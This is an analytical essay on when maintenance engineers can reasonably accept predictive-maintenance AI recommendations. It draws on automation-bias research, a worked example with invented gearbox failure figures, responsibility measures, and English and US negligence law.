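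The company had bought PredictFix to identify trucks that were about to fail, but the whole saving came from helping technicians avoid unnecessary repairs. Without the tool, technicians had sometimes greatly overestimated the risk and carried out expensive repairs on sound engines, which they almost stopped doing when they used it. On the lower estimate, repair costs fell by about $300 per truck per year, while breakdown costs rose by about $60, equivalent to one extra breakdown a year for every 83 trucks.

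For any one truck, however, the absence of a high-severity alert was weak evidence of a healthy engine, because nearly four-fifths of breakdowns came without one. Calculated from the same figures, the risk of a breakdown was about 1.2% in a week with no high-severity alert, compared with 1.5% across all weeks. The absence of an alert was useful mainly because it reassured technicians who would otherwise have been too worried, and because an occasional extra breakdown cost the company less than the repairs it avoided. This reasoning would need to be revised for a machine that can injure someone when it fails.

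Harris and Yellen also suggest in a footnote that a technician who used to repair too much, for fear of criticism, might relax once she has the tool, because the absence of an alert gives her "cover" if the truck breaks down. They do not test this hypothetical. If they are right, technicians rely on the tool partly to protect themselves from blame, and the employer benefits from this reliance as long as nothing serious goes wrong.

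The study's design is weak in three ways: it had no comparison fleet without the tool, a pandemic separated the two periods, and the savings come from a simulation. The estimates also assume that technicians knew nothing relevant to the risk of breakdown beyond the recorded data. This is a fair simplification for an economic study of a heavily instrumented truck. But it excludes evidence such as a driver's complaint about a strange noise or a smell of coolant in the yard, and the use of such evidence is what separates independent judgement from deference. A technician who thought hard about every alert and one who simply followed the tool whenever the cost was acceptable could look identical in these data. The study is therefore good evidence that decisions improved, but almost no evidence of how technicians reached them. Harris (2025) still listed it as a working paper in his CV that July.

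### Two errors of automation bias

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes the two characteristic errors of automation bias. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when an engineer leaves a cracked gear in service. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice without checking it against other information, as when an engineer replaces a sound bearing on the system's mistaken diagnosis.

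Advice to keep running falls between errors of commission and errors of omission. Engineer B accepted an explicit recommendation, which looks like commission, but the recommendation was to do nothing, so the practical result is the same as if the system had issued no alert. The main difference is that accepting a 30-day estimate leaves at least a click in the record, while a missing alert gives the engineer nothing to click on.

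A mistake of either kind does not prove automation bias, because a person can rely on a system as much as its record warrants and still make a mistake when the system is wrong.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 peer-reviewed studies, published between January 2015 and April 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. Citing earlier reviews, they report that people are more likely to trust a system unduly when its output is hard to verify, especially if they are already overloaded. Experience reduces this tendency but does not eliminate it. Greater accuracy can make the problem worse, because people who find a system reliable often stop examining its output. In the S-92A case, the output was hard to verify.

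The review is more useful for identifying the conditions that encourage automation bias than for estimating how common it is. Romeo and Conti included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, and experimenters who study errors generally have to design tasks in which errors can happen. We therefore cannot infer from a high error rate in such a task how often a maintenance engineer accepts a wrong forecast on a normal shift.

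### Rejection and false alarms

Researchers who study maintenance have worried more about people rejecting a system's recommendations than about people following them too readily. *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0* (2022), by Bas van Oudenhoven and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology, builds on repeated findings that decision-makers often refuse to adopt system-generated advice. It concludes that they are more likely to accept a system if they trust the model and its maker, keep some control over the decision and have the mental capacity to deal with the advice, and if the organisation gives the decision to the right people. According to Badings (2022), who announced the paper for the same research programme, the team discussed its propositions with six experts. The conclusions are therefore informed opinion about acceptance, and the paper did not measure how often engineers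 rejected recommendations.

In later work, the Eindhoven team interviewed people who make maintenance decisions at two companies, asking how they used their current tools and how they would respond to more advanced ones (van Oudenhoven, 2025, *Behavioral Maintenance Management*). Answers to the second question need some caution because they are hypothetical, like the East Palestine analyst's account of what he would have done about an alert he never saw.

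Refusing to adopt a system is also different from rejecting a particular recommendation. *Predictive Maintenance Uptake High Despite Privacy, Security Challenges* (Batey, 2026) reports a conference panel's claim that the overwhelming majority of business-aviation customers use their manufacturers' predictive maintenance. The panelists were manufacturers, who have an interest in saying so. Even if they are right, a customer can subscribe to a service while its engineers ignore many of the alerts.

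Engineers can have good reasons to ignore recommendations. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026), a review, describes technicians' resistance to opaque models as "not irrational", because such models can make silent errors and it is hard to tell where they stop being valid. False alarms are a more familiar reason. In Harris and Yellen's fleet, the median truck generated 136 fault codes a month, not counting the prediction tool's alerts, and technicians described the rate of false positives as extremely high. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (October 2026) suggests that aircraft maintenance has the same problem.

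A model's warnings of imminent failure can be wrong far more often than its predictions that no failure is near. In *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, Dimidov and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort Scania trucks into five classes, from 0 for trucks with no failure near to 4 for those closest to failure, and scored it by the total cost of its errors. On the test data, the model put 3,052 trucks in class 4, but only 51 belonged there. It put 1,770 in class 0, and all but 14 of those were correct.

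An engineer who worked with such a model for long would learn to dismiss its most urgent warning and trust its all-clear, and would usually be right. But the model had put eight of the 60 trucks closest to failure in class 0, its all-clear. Repeated false alarms give an engineer reason to doubt the alarms, but not the all-clears. If anything, a low alarm threshold makes the absence of an alarm more trustworthy, so the engineer is less likely to suspect an occasional missed fault.

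Romeo and Conti note that reliability influences trust more than anything else, and that a system's first failure can badly damage trust. Losing trust in a system does not necessarily improve an engineer's judgement. An engineer who dismisses an alert because the last ten were false, without looking at the machine, has weighed no more evidence about that machine than one who accepts every alert. So the low repair rate after PredictFix alerts does not show that technicians thought carefully about the alerts they did not act on.

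### Do explanations help people catch wrong advice?

If engineers can't trust a model blindly or check it easily, an obvious remedy is to show them what its predictions are based on. One common method, SHAP, assigns each input a share of the prediction, so an engineer might see that oil temperature contributed most to a warning.

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, tested this idea in a simulated maintenance task at the University of Toronto. They trained 24 chemical engineering students to judge whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. The students could work out the answer themselves from sensor graphs and a table of probabilities. They also saw the system's estimate in all 48 trials. The researchers had made this estimate wrong in eight trials, in which the system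 had either used the wrong measurements or given measurements the wrong weights.

Each student worked through four versions of the display. One gave no explanation, another showed how much each measurement had contributed to the estimate, a third showed the if-then rules behind it, and the fourth showed both. None of the explanations significantly improved the students' ability to reject wrong estimates or accept correct ones. They also didn't significantly change trust, workload or response time.

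The experiment directly tested whether people can catch bad maintenance advice. The students had some advantages over a working engineer, including a correct method, the necessary data and no machine waiting to restart. However, each student saw only two wrong estimates per display, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. With the display of contributions, the odds of rejecting a wrong estimate were 1.43 times those with no explanation. The reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 3.4, which includes both moderate harm and a large improvement. The result is a reason not to assume that explanations work, but it is too imprecise to show that they do not. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues also simplified the model heavily to make the task manageable, and they acknowledge that a less restricted version might have helped participants more.

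A more encouraging result comes from visual inspection. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which inspectors used heatmaps, which colour the part of an image where a model has found an anomaly. The heatmaps raised the share of defects they detected from 82.0% to 93.0% without slowing them down. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on defective and sound items, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, which implies that the share of sound items they wrongly rejected fell from about 4.8% to 0.4%.

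The difference is probably because an inspector can look where the heatmap points and check the circuit board himself. An engineer can use a chart of contributions to see which readings affected the model's output, but he still has to find out whether those readings are right and whether the model should have used them. Inspection is also easier than maintenance because any defect is already there, whereas an estimate of remaining life concerns damage that has yet to happen. A rise in overall accuracy does not show how often inspectors overruled the model when it was wrong.

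Romeo and Conti's review supports this reading. They conclude that explanations can make people more willing to accept a system without making their decisions more accurate, and that highly technical or overly simple explanations may strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced staff. They see more promise in designs that make people do some checking themselves. For the gearbox, that could mean a display that shows last month's sidebands beside this month's and prompts the engineer to judge whether they have grown before it shows the 30-day estimate.

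### How common is unexamined acceptance?

None of these studies measured how often maintenance engineers accept a recommendation without examining it. Harris and Yellen had no record of what technicians thought before an alert or checked after it, and the Eindhoven interviews were about motives.

How engineers use the recommendations probably depends on whether the system has raised an alarm. Technicians in the truck fleet made no same-week repair after nearly two-thirds of high-severity alerts, so they did not usually follow alerts automatically. But a technician with 30 trucks had about 120,000 new measurements a day, so he cannot have studied the data for every truck without an alert. He must have routinely assumed that those trucks were fine because nothing suggested otherwise. The company could hardly have run its fleet any other way, and the assumption was correct for most trucks in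 most weeks.

The gearbox engineer has one machine in front of him and an explicit recommendation to keep it running, so he has a much better opportunity to check than the technician with 30 trucks and no alerts. However, there are no field data on how often engineers do check.

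## When is it reasonable to follow the system?

We can work out when accepting a recommendation unchecked is a reasonable risk without knowing how often engineers do it. It depends on how likely the machine is to fail after the system has cleared it, how serious a failure would be, how much time and money a check would take, and what else the engineer knows.

### The gearbox in figures

Suppose that 2% of gearboxes like the one on the conveyor fail within 30 days. The system flags 90% of those that are going to fail. It clears 95% of the sound ones with the message "no action needed", which stands in here for the 30-day recommendation. A failure costs £400,000 more than a planned repair, and a £5,000 inspection always finds a developing fault in time to prevent the failure. All these figures are invented. For 10,000 gearboxes, they give the following numbers:

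| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will fail within 30 days | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The engineer's gearbox is one of the 9,330 that the system has cleared. Of these, 20 will fail, so the chance of failure is about 0.21%. A failure costs £400,000, so if he accepts the recommendation, his expected loss (the average over many such decisions) is about £860. An inspection would cost £5,000. Accepting is therefore reasonable, even if this gearbox turns out to be one of the 20.

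As in Harris and Yellen's model of truck repairs, the engineer should act when the chance of failure exceeds the cost of acting divided by the cost of a failure. Here, an inspection costs £5,000 and a failure costs £400,000, so the threshold is 1.25%. Without the system, the chance of failure would be 2% and the expected loss £8,000, so he ought to inspect every gearbox. He can reasonably leave this one alone only because the system has given it the all-clear.

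Following the system saves the employer nearly £39 million. Inspecting all 10,000 gearboxes would cost £50 million, while inspecting only the 670 flagged ones costs £3.35 million and the 20 missed failures cost another £8 million. But the employer accepts those 20 failures, which inspecting every gearbox would have prevented.

### A noise the system did not hear

Now suppose that the engineer hears the gearbox grinding. The noise is 20 times likelier in a gearbox that is about to fail than in a sound one, and it is independent of the data the system used. By Bayes' theorem, he can multiply the odds of failure by this figure, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

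(20 / 9,310) × 20 ≈ 0.043

Odds of 0.043 to 1 are a chance of about 4.1%. The expected loss from accepting rises to about £16,500, more than three times the cost of an inspection, so the engineer should inspect.

Much weaker evidence would have been enough. The threshold of 1.25% corresponds to odds of 1.25 to 98.75, about 5.9 times the odds after the all-clear, so any independent evidence more than 5.9 times as likely with a fault as without one should change the decision, even if failure remains improbable. An engineer who inspects after hearing the noise will still find a healthy gearbox about 23 times out of 24, and his manager may well think him too cautious.

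Douer and Meyer (2018) explain in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* that a rational user of a warning system needs different amounts of evidence to overrule it, depending on its output. If the system had flagged this gearbox, the chance of failure would have been about 27%. To leave it running, the engineer would have needed evidence about 29 times as likely to appear in a sound gearbox as in a failing one. Overruling an all-clear takes much less evidence than overruling an alarm, because a failure costs 80 times as much as an inspection.

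This calculation depends heavily on the noise being independent of the system's prediction. *Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics* (2026), which combines a sensor-based prediction with separate information about wear, warns that the two may overlap if the sensor data already reflect wear, for instance through a trip meter or the time since the last maintenance. The noise could overlap with the system's prediction in a similar way. Suppose that 60% of failing gearboxes grind and 3% of sound ones do, which gives the ratio of 20. The system monitors vibration, so it may catch most of the noisy faults and miss mainly quiet ones. If only 15% of the faults it misses make the noise, the ratio among cleared gearboxes falls to 5 and the expected loss to about £4,250, so accepting the recommendation is reasonable again.

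For the same reason, Engineer A probably learned more from the oil report, which the system does not receive, than from the vibration spectrum, which it had already analysed. The spectrum was still worth opening because it might have shown that the system had misread the signal.

Engineer B, who accepted the recommendation within 20 seconds, had heard no noise, and on these figures he was right not to order a £5,000 inspection. His decision to check nothing at all is much harder to defend, because much cheaper checks were available. If an engineer listened to all 9,330 cleared gearboxes and inspected any that were grinding, with the noise again independent of the system's data, he would inspect about 291 at a cost of £1.46 million. He would find 12 of the 20 faults, which would save £4.8 million. The net gain is about £360 for every gearbox he listens to, so listening is worthwhile unless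 it costs more than that. The same is true of reading an oil report of similar value.

The check is valuable only because it identifies the right gearboxes. If the engineer overruled the system on 291 cleared gearboxes chosen at random, he would find, on average, fewer than one of the 20 faults. Guo and colleagues measure reliance by how often a person goes with the system when the two disagree. They therefore distinguish between losses from relying on the system too much or too little and losses from being unable to tell one situation from another.

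### The dairy control room

In some jobs, the operator's own evidence is almost never strong enough to change the decision. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied such a job at a cheese factory in Israel, where an operator and a shift supervisor watch 30 milk containers from a control room. When a container runs empty, its sensor triggers an alert and the operator presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, an electrical short makes a sensor report that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk, and about five minutes later the production line starts producing a green product. To avoid this, he can walk to the container, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes about 15 minutes.

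Each container runs empty 4.8 times a day on average, so 99.975% of alerts are correct. The operators estimated that they would be right 90% of the time if they judged from memory whether a container was empty. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and checking one that is empty costs 750 shekels in lost production.

Even when an alert arrives for a container that the operator believes still holds milk, the chance that he is right is only about 0.22%. The expected cost is about 11 shekels if he presses the button and about 748 if he checks. The best policy is therefore to press the button after every alert, whatever he remembers.

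Douer and colleagues then calculated the operator's causal responsibility, using the measure that Douer and Meyer had proposed:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the operator's action and Y is the system's output. The entropy H(X) measures how hard the action is to predict before we know the output, and the conditional entropy H(X|Y) measures how hard it is to predict once we do. The ratio H(X|Y)/H(X) is the share of the initial uncertainty that the output does not resolve. It is 0 if the output completely determines the action and 1 if the two are independent.

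Conditional entropy equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the action and the output. Douer and colleagues mistakenly print H(X) instead of H(Y), an error that does not appear in the original 2018 paper. It does not affect their result, because the three entropies are equal for an operator who flushes a container after every alert and at no other time.

They find that the operator has zero responsibility, because anyone who knows whether there was an alert knows what he did, so he added nothing of his own. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer (2019) similarly concludes from laboratory work that when a system is much more capable than the people it assists, their causal contribution is small even if they formally hold a major role.

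The operator's colleagues judged his actions very differently. Douer et al. described three incidents to five people at the factory: a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production-line worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer. Each rated, from 0 to 100%, how properly the operator in the story had acted and how responsible he was for the loss.

In one incident, the operator obeyed a false alert during a busy morning and ruined a full container, at a cost of 10,000 shekels. The real operator thought the man in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The supervisor and both managers held him fully responsible, and the production worker judged him similarly. The supervisor and the managers said he should have consulted the shift supervisor, who was away from the control room.

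In another case, the loss was 2,000 shekels, and the operator remembered filling the container some hours earlier, so the alert seemed plausible. The supervisor and the managers now held him only partly responsible, though the production worker still blamed him entirely.

In the remaining incident, the operator doubted an alert, went to look and found the container empty. The delay cost 750 shekels. By the study's figures, he should have pressed the button instead. Most of the five thought he had acted correctly, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker held him responsible for the delay. The supervisor therefore held the operator responsible for a loss both when he failed to check and when he checked.

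Douer et al. compare these ratings to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's conduct by their character rather than their circumstances. The study had only one respondent for each job, so it cannot show how common such views are, and Douer et al. call the answers anecdotal. Larger experiments are a better guide to how people assign blame. A calculated score of zero also does not prove the operator's colleagues wrong, because the score measures causal responsibility and they may have been thinking of his duties or whether he had been careless.

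### Averages and single decisions

The score of zero also depends on treating everything the operator might remember as equally good evidence. A memory that is 90% accurate has a likelihood ratio of only 9 to 1. To justify a 15-minute check, the operator needs evidence that is about 595 times more likely if the alert is false than if it is true, or about 300 times more likely when 10,000 shekels' worth of milk is at stake. An ordinary impression that the container should be full is much weaker evidence than that.

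In the incident with the full container, however, someone had filled it about half an hour before the alert. A container normally lasts about four hours, so this one could hardly have been empty unless something unusual had happened or the person had confused it with another. That may well be enough evidence to justify checking. Whether it reaches 300 to 1 depends on how often people confuse containers, which the study did not measure.

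The absent supervisor had filled the container, and the story does not suggest that the operator knew. The operator was right to press the button unless he did know, in which case the average policy was no longer a good guide and the score of zero would leave out the most important fact. The supervisor's suggestion that the operator should have called deserves more attention than it gets in the study, which considers only pressing the button or making the 15-minute trip. With lost production at 50 shekels a minute and 10,000 shekels at stake, evidence of only about 20 to 1 would be enough to justify a one-minute call. An ordinary memory provides weaker evidence than that, but the factory could have supplied much better evidence by displaying the time of the last filling beside each alert.

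The gearbox example shows the same problem with averages. An engineer who listens to every gearbox the system clears, inspects those that grind and also inspects everything the system flags scores about 0.41 on the measure. His score is the same whether or not he hears grinding on a given day. The measure describes how he works in the long run, which may help an employer decide whether the job gives him anything useful to do, but it doesn't describe what he knew when he accepted a particular recommendation.

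A high score is not a sign of good judgement either. An engineer who ignored the system and tossed a coin would score 1, because the system's output would not help us predict what he would do. An engineer who carefully read every oil report and never found a reason to disagree would score 0, the same as one who read none. The measure cannot distinguish A from B if A's checks always support the system.

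In a later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) accept that the average cannot be applied to a single past event, and propose two measures that can. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. In their example, a warning system's output implies a 72% chance of a real problem, while the operator's own observation implies 1%. Together they imply 8%, much closer to the operator's figure, and the measure credits him with 79% of the information. He ignores the warning, and the problem turns out to be real. Douer and Meyer still rate his decision as entirely reasonable, because it would have been right 92% of the time.

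This is a clear improvement because it judges the operator on what he knew. But the share of information can be misleading too. For the grinding gearbox, the chance of failure is 0.21% given only the system's all-clear, 29% given only the noise, and 4.1% given both. By their formula, the engineer contributed only about 30% of the information, even though the noise is the only reason he should inspect.

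Their other measure rates how reasonable the chosen action was. It raises *e* to the power of that action's expected value, then divides the result by the same quantity for the best available action. This score depends on the units. An engineer who leaves the grinding gearbox running scores about 0.00001 if we count in thousands of pounds and 0.89 if we count in hundreds of thousands. It is safer to compare the expected loss of £16,500 directly with an inspection that costs £5,000.

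### Where the figures may be wrong

So far the engineer has known exactly how reliable the system is. In practice, he usually has to rely on published or advertised figures, which may be far too high. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 papers published that year on detecting bearing faults from vibration. Sixteen reported results of 98% or better. But 17 had divided their data at random or by operating condition, and the other did not explain how it had divided its data. Recordings of the same bearing could therefore appear in both the training and the test data, so a model could score well by recognising the bearing rather than the fault.

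To measure the effect, Vieira and colleagues trained a model and changed only the recordings they tested it on. On a widely used dataset from Case Western Reserve University, its AUC was 1.00 for bearings it had been trained on under a different load and 0.63 for bearings that were not in the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On data from Paderborn University, the AUC was 0.87 for bearings from the training data under new operating conditions and 0.54 for bearings that were not in it. A maintenance engineer needs the result for bearings outside the training data, because the plant will fit new ones.

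When they kept the bearings properly separate and set the best model for each dataset to catch 90% of faults, the false-alarm rate ranged from 6.5% to 60%, depending on the data and the type of fault. The gearbox system's rate of 5% is lower than any of these. Even a rate of 60% would leave a cleared gearbox with only a 0.5% chance of failure, so accepting an all-clear would still be reasonable, though the system would flag most of the sound gearboxes. Missed faults matter more than false alarms to an engineer advised to keep a gearbox running. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, accepting an all-clear is better than inspecting the cleared gearbox as long as the system catches more than about 41% of failing gearboxes.

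Unfamiliar operating conditions can push a system below even that modest standard. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* notes that models trained on healthy data generally assume that the data cover the healthy conditions they will meet later. In *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, Sun and Fink (2025) tested what happens when this assumption is false, using data from an industrial-scale rig that carries mixtures of air and water. Without adaptation to the new conditions, a model had an AUC of 0.96 for a blocked air supply but only 0.50 for a diverted flow, which is no better than chance. Their method raised the latter to 0.78. A system can be excellent at detecting one fault and useless for another on the same equipment, so the engineer needs to know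 which faults a claim of "90% detection" covers.

The sensors may also be at fault. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, note that a sensor can drift or stick at its last valid reading "while still looking plausible". They added simulated faults of this kind to four real datasets, including 65 channels from a wind turbine, and found that models with the smallest errors on clean data could deteriorate sharply. The models forecast quantities such as the turbine's power output, so the results do not show how many machine faults a maintenance system would miss. But an accelerometer stuck at a healthy reading will keep producing an all-clear whatever happens to the gearbox.

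The starting figure of 2% may also be too low for the conveyor's gearbox, because the system had already detected some wear in it and worn gearboxes probably fail more often than average. If more than about 11% of comparable gearboxes fail within 30 days, an all-clear of this quality is no longer enough to rely on.

The £400,000 is the hardest figure to defend because it leaves out any harm to the worker who was standing nearby. Douer and Meyer observe that the values in such calculations are usually not monetary, and that a system's designers may value outcomes differently from its operators. If we put harm to people in pounds, the engineer should inspect even without a noise once the total cost of a failure exceeds about £2.3 million. That total should reflect both how likely a failure is to hurt someone and how badly.

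Putting a price on injury does not make the comparison fair, because the employer saves £5,000 by not inspecting while the worker bears the risk and may never have heard of the recommendation. A low expected loss would not by itself show that the engineer had met the legal standard of care. The comparison also omits the option of keeping people away from the conveyor until someone has inspected it, which may cost little and prevents injury even if the gearbox fails.

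### When deference is a sound policy

An employer can reasonably let its engineers defer to a system that has performed well on machines outside its training data, under the loads and for the faults that matter in the employer's plant. The expected loss from missed faults, including injuries, must also be lower than the cost of checking, and someone must keep comparing the system's advice with what later happens to the machines. Lange similarly requires sustained accuracy, regular reliability checks and a way for users to notice when they should stop deferring. He thinks few current AI systems will easily qualify.

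An employer that adopts such a policy should also expect some failures. With a 0.21% chance of failure after each clearance, a plant with 100 of these gearboxes, each cleared every month, would have two or three failures a year among the cleared ones. If that is too many, the policy is wrong, even if each decision looks reasonable on its own.

Lange distinguishes counter-evidence from reasons to doubt the reliability of the evidence itself, and either can be enough to make an engineer stop deferring. The grinding noise is counter-evidence because it raises the chance of failure. A stuck sensor makes the all-clear uninformative without indicating a fault. The chance of failure then returns to 2%, which is high enough to justify an inspection. To inspect on this ground, the engineer would have to think there was at least about a 56% chance that the sensor was stuck. A vague suspicion falls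 short of that, but it could still be a good reason to spend ten minutes testing the sensor.

The engineer can notice either kind of reason only if he looks for it and has the skill to recognise it. Lange worries that experts who always follow a system will lose that skill. An engineer who has not listened to a gearbox for years may no longer know which noises matter, and he would then miss the 12 extra faults that he could have found by listening.

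Even a sound policy of deference therefore has to include a brief check of whatever the system cannot detect. For the conveyor, this means reading the oil report, listening to the gearbox and confirming that the sensor still responds. Engineer B did none of these things, so he would have accepted the 30-day estimate just as quickly if the metal content of the oil had doubled.

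## When is an engineer who followed the system negligent?

A worker who sues Engineer B for negligence has to prove that B owed him a duty of care, that B breached it by falling below the standard of care, and that the breach caused him a loss. He does not have to prove why B agreed with the system. The court judges B's conduct against the standard of care, so deferring to the system is neither a defence nor automatically a breach. B is in breach only if a competent engineer in his position would have checked something before accepting the recommendation. Engineer A, who did check, can still be in breach if he judged his findings badly.

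### Duty and loss

An engineer owes a duty of care to people working near a machine if his carelessness could foreseeably injure them, and it makes little difference that he uses software to do his job. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 illustrates this with the example of a radiologist. According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, she owes the patient a duty whether she reads the scan with AI or with the naked eye.

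A negligence claim requires a loss, and the worker's injury is one. If B had accepted 500 recommendations without reading them and no machine had failed, nobody could have sued him for negligence, however careless he had been. A court will therefore look mainly at his decision to accept the one recommendation that came before the failure.

### The standard of care

In English law, someone who exercises a special skill must show the skill of an ordinary skilled person in the same field. The Oxford legal scholar Amelie Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, traces the modern test to *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A hospital gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or manual restraint, and the convulsions severely injured him. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use either precaution. The hospital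 was not liable, because a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper.

*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limits the protection that *Bolam* would give B. If engineers at most plants accept recommendations within 20 seconds, B followed his profession's practice, but the House of Lords held in *Bolitho* that professional opinion protects a defendant only if it has a logical basis. Where a practice involves risk, the experts who defend it must have weighed that risk against the benefits. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), in which a defendant failed this test. A general practitioner had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital. The chance of serious harm was small, but the harm would be so grave that the court found the decision indefensible.

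An all-clear for a gearbox with people working beside it raises a similar problem. The chance of failure is low, but the injury may be severe and a further check is available. The oil report takes two minutes to read, and the system never receives it. An expert witness defending B would have to explain why it made sense to ignore the report, and it would not be enough to say that everyone does.

Since there are no field data on how often engineers check, the court would depend on such witnesses, and on manuals and company procedures. If a manual prescribes a specific task, as it did for the metal particle in G-REDL's gearbox, the witnesses have little to argue about. Following the applicable guidance is good evidence of reasonable care but, as Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* points out, under *Bolitho* it is not a complete defence. The flowchart for the S-92A helicopter left out the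 tool that showed the failing bearing. An engineer who followed the flowchart exactly would have had a strong defence, unless any competent engineer would have noticed the omission.

Negligence law varies between US states, though Lawfare describes the gist everywhere as "undue carelessness". US courts have traditionally held doctors to the customary practice of their profession, but in most other fields custom is only evidence of what counts as reasonable care. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm that working radios would have warned them about. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

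Hand later suggested in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947) that a defendant who fails to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the severity of that harm. Berz notes that this formula is not part of English doctrine, but English judges weigh much the same factors without the arithmetic: the size of the risk, the seriousness of the harm, the burden of avoiding it and the social value of the activity.

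On the invented gearbox figures, B would be negligent under Hand's test for failing to listen to the gearbox or read the oil report, because either check would have taken a few minutes and was worth about £360 on average, before counting any harm to the worker. The test would not require him to order a £5,000 inspection.

### What the taskforce counts as careless use

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce treats AI as a tool and applies the ordinary professional standard to its use. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", which the court will determine from expert evidence and any regulatory guidance. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, Tom Whittaker, a solicitor who belonged to the expert group the drafters consulted, lists the conduct that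 the statement regards as potentially negligent: using AI inappropriately, choosing an unsuitable model, or failing to carry out due diligence on it, test it or validate its output.

The taskforce had in mind professionals who choose their own tools, such as solicitors. A maintenance engineer generally uses the system his employer bought, so complaints about an unsuitable model, due diligence or testing will mostly be against the employer. The complaint that concerns B is that he did not check the output. According to the statement, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, a professional is "likely to be found negligent" if he does not oversee what the system produces.

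That leaves open how much oversight is enough, so it doesn't condemn B as clearly as it seems to. A&O Shearman explains oversight as putting a "human in the loop". B was in the loop, since the conveyor could not keep running on the system's advice until he clicked "accept". If his click counts as oversight, the requirement means very little. But an engineer with 60 recommendations to clear in a shift cannot examine each one thoroughly, and doing so would be wasteful for most of the machines.

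Vos (2026), the taskforce's chair, says in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* that no AI output should enter the legal process without human checking. But he predicts that a judge presented with 1,000 machine recommendations will inevitably end up approving them. A "situation-specific" standard has to allow for this pressure. An engineer with little time could reasonably skip the machines that endanger nobody and spend a few minutes on those with people beside them. If B had time for that and did not do it, he risks being found negligent. If he had no time at all, the worker has a better case against whoever set the workload.

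Clyde & Co also reports that a professional who does not understand an AI tool well enough will find it hard to show that he used it with reasonable care. B needs to know, not how an autoencoder works, but which sensors the system reads and which faults it can detect. Otherwise he cannot tell that the oil report contains anything new.

A professional can also be negligent for failing to use AI. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) gives the statement's examples, including a radiologist who does not use a highly effective, reasonably priced system for finding tumours, and an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a very large volume of transactions. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* made the same kind of mistake. An engineer who switched off the monitoring because he trusted his ears would be in a similar position if competent engineers elsewhere relied on such monitoring.

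The statement is not binding, and Mills & Reeve quotes it as saying that it "is not intended to be legal advice". It may still influence courts. Legal Futures reports that, according to the taskforce, English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. But the statement discusses professional negligence by people who serve clients and patients, so a court would have to extend it by analogy to an engineer whose carelessness injures a fellow worker.

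### When following or rejecting the advice is a breach

Berz gives a medical example that is the closest analogy to a recommendation to keep equipment running. An AI tool for detecting neurological tumours early misses one, the doctor investigates no further, and the harm is irreversible by the time anyone finds the tumour. Berz thinks that a doctor who relies on a tool endorsed by an authoritative body has, on the face of it, acted reasonably. This defence is weaker if the doctor used the tool outside its intended scope, ignored a limitation in its manual or overlooked conflicting evidence about the patient. If the consequences could be grave and nobody can tell why the tool gave its output, the doctor may have a duty to inquire further.

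If none of these exceptions applies, the doctor acted reasonably and the tool was wrong. Clyde & Co expects the defendant in such a case to argue that there was no breach, and the injured patient to seek compensation from the developer or supplier. An engineer is in the same position when the system misses a fault that no sensible check would have revealed.

The argument from endorsement is weaker for B than for Berz's doctor. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence evaluates medical technology and publishes guidance on its use. B is more likely to have only his employer's decision to buy the system and the supplier's accuracy figures, which may come from tests on bearings whose data was used to train the model. His best argument is that his employer told him to rely on the system, and that a competent employee would have done so.

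A is in a much better position, but he could still have fallen below the standard despite his checks. Suppose the sidebands had doubled and he put the change down to a heavier load without looking at the load record. If no responsible body of engineers would have read the spectrum that way, he is in breach, and his notes help to prove it. On the original facts, the sidebands and the oil were both steady, so he probably acted reasonably even though the gearbox failed. The legal test is whether his choice was reasonable when he made it, and the accident nine days later does not change that.

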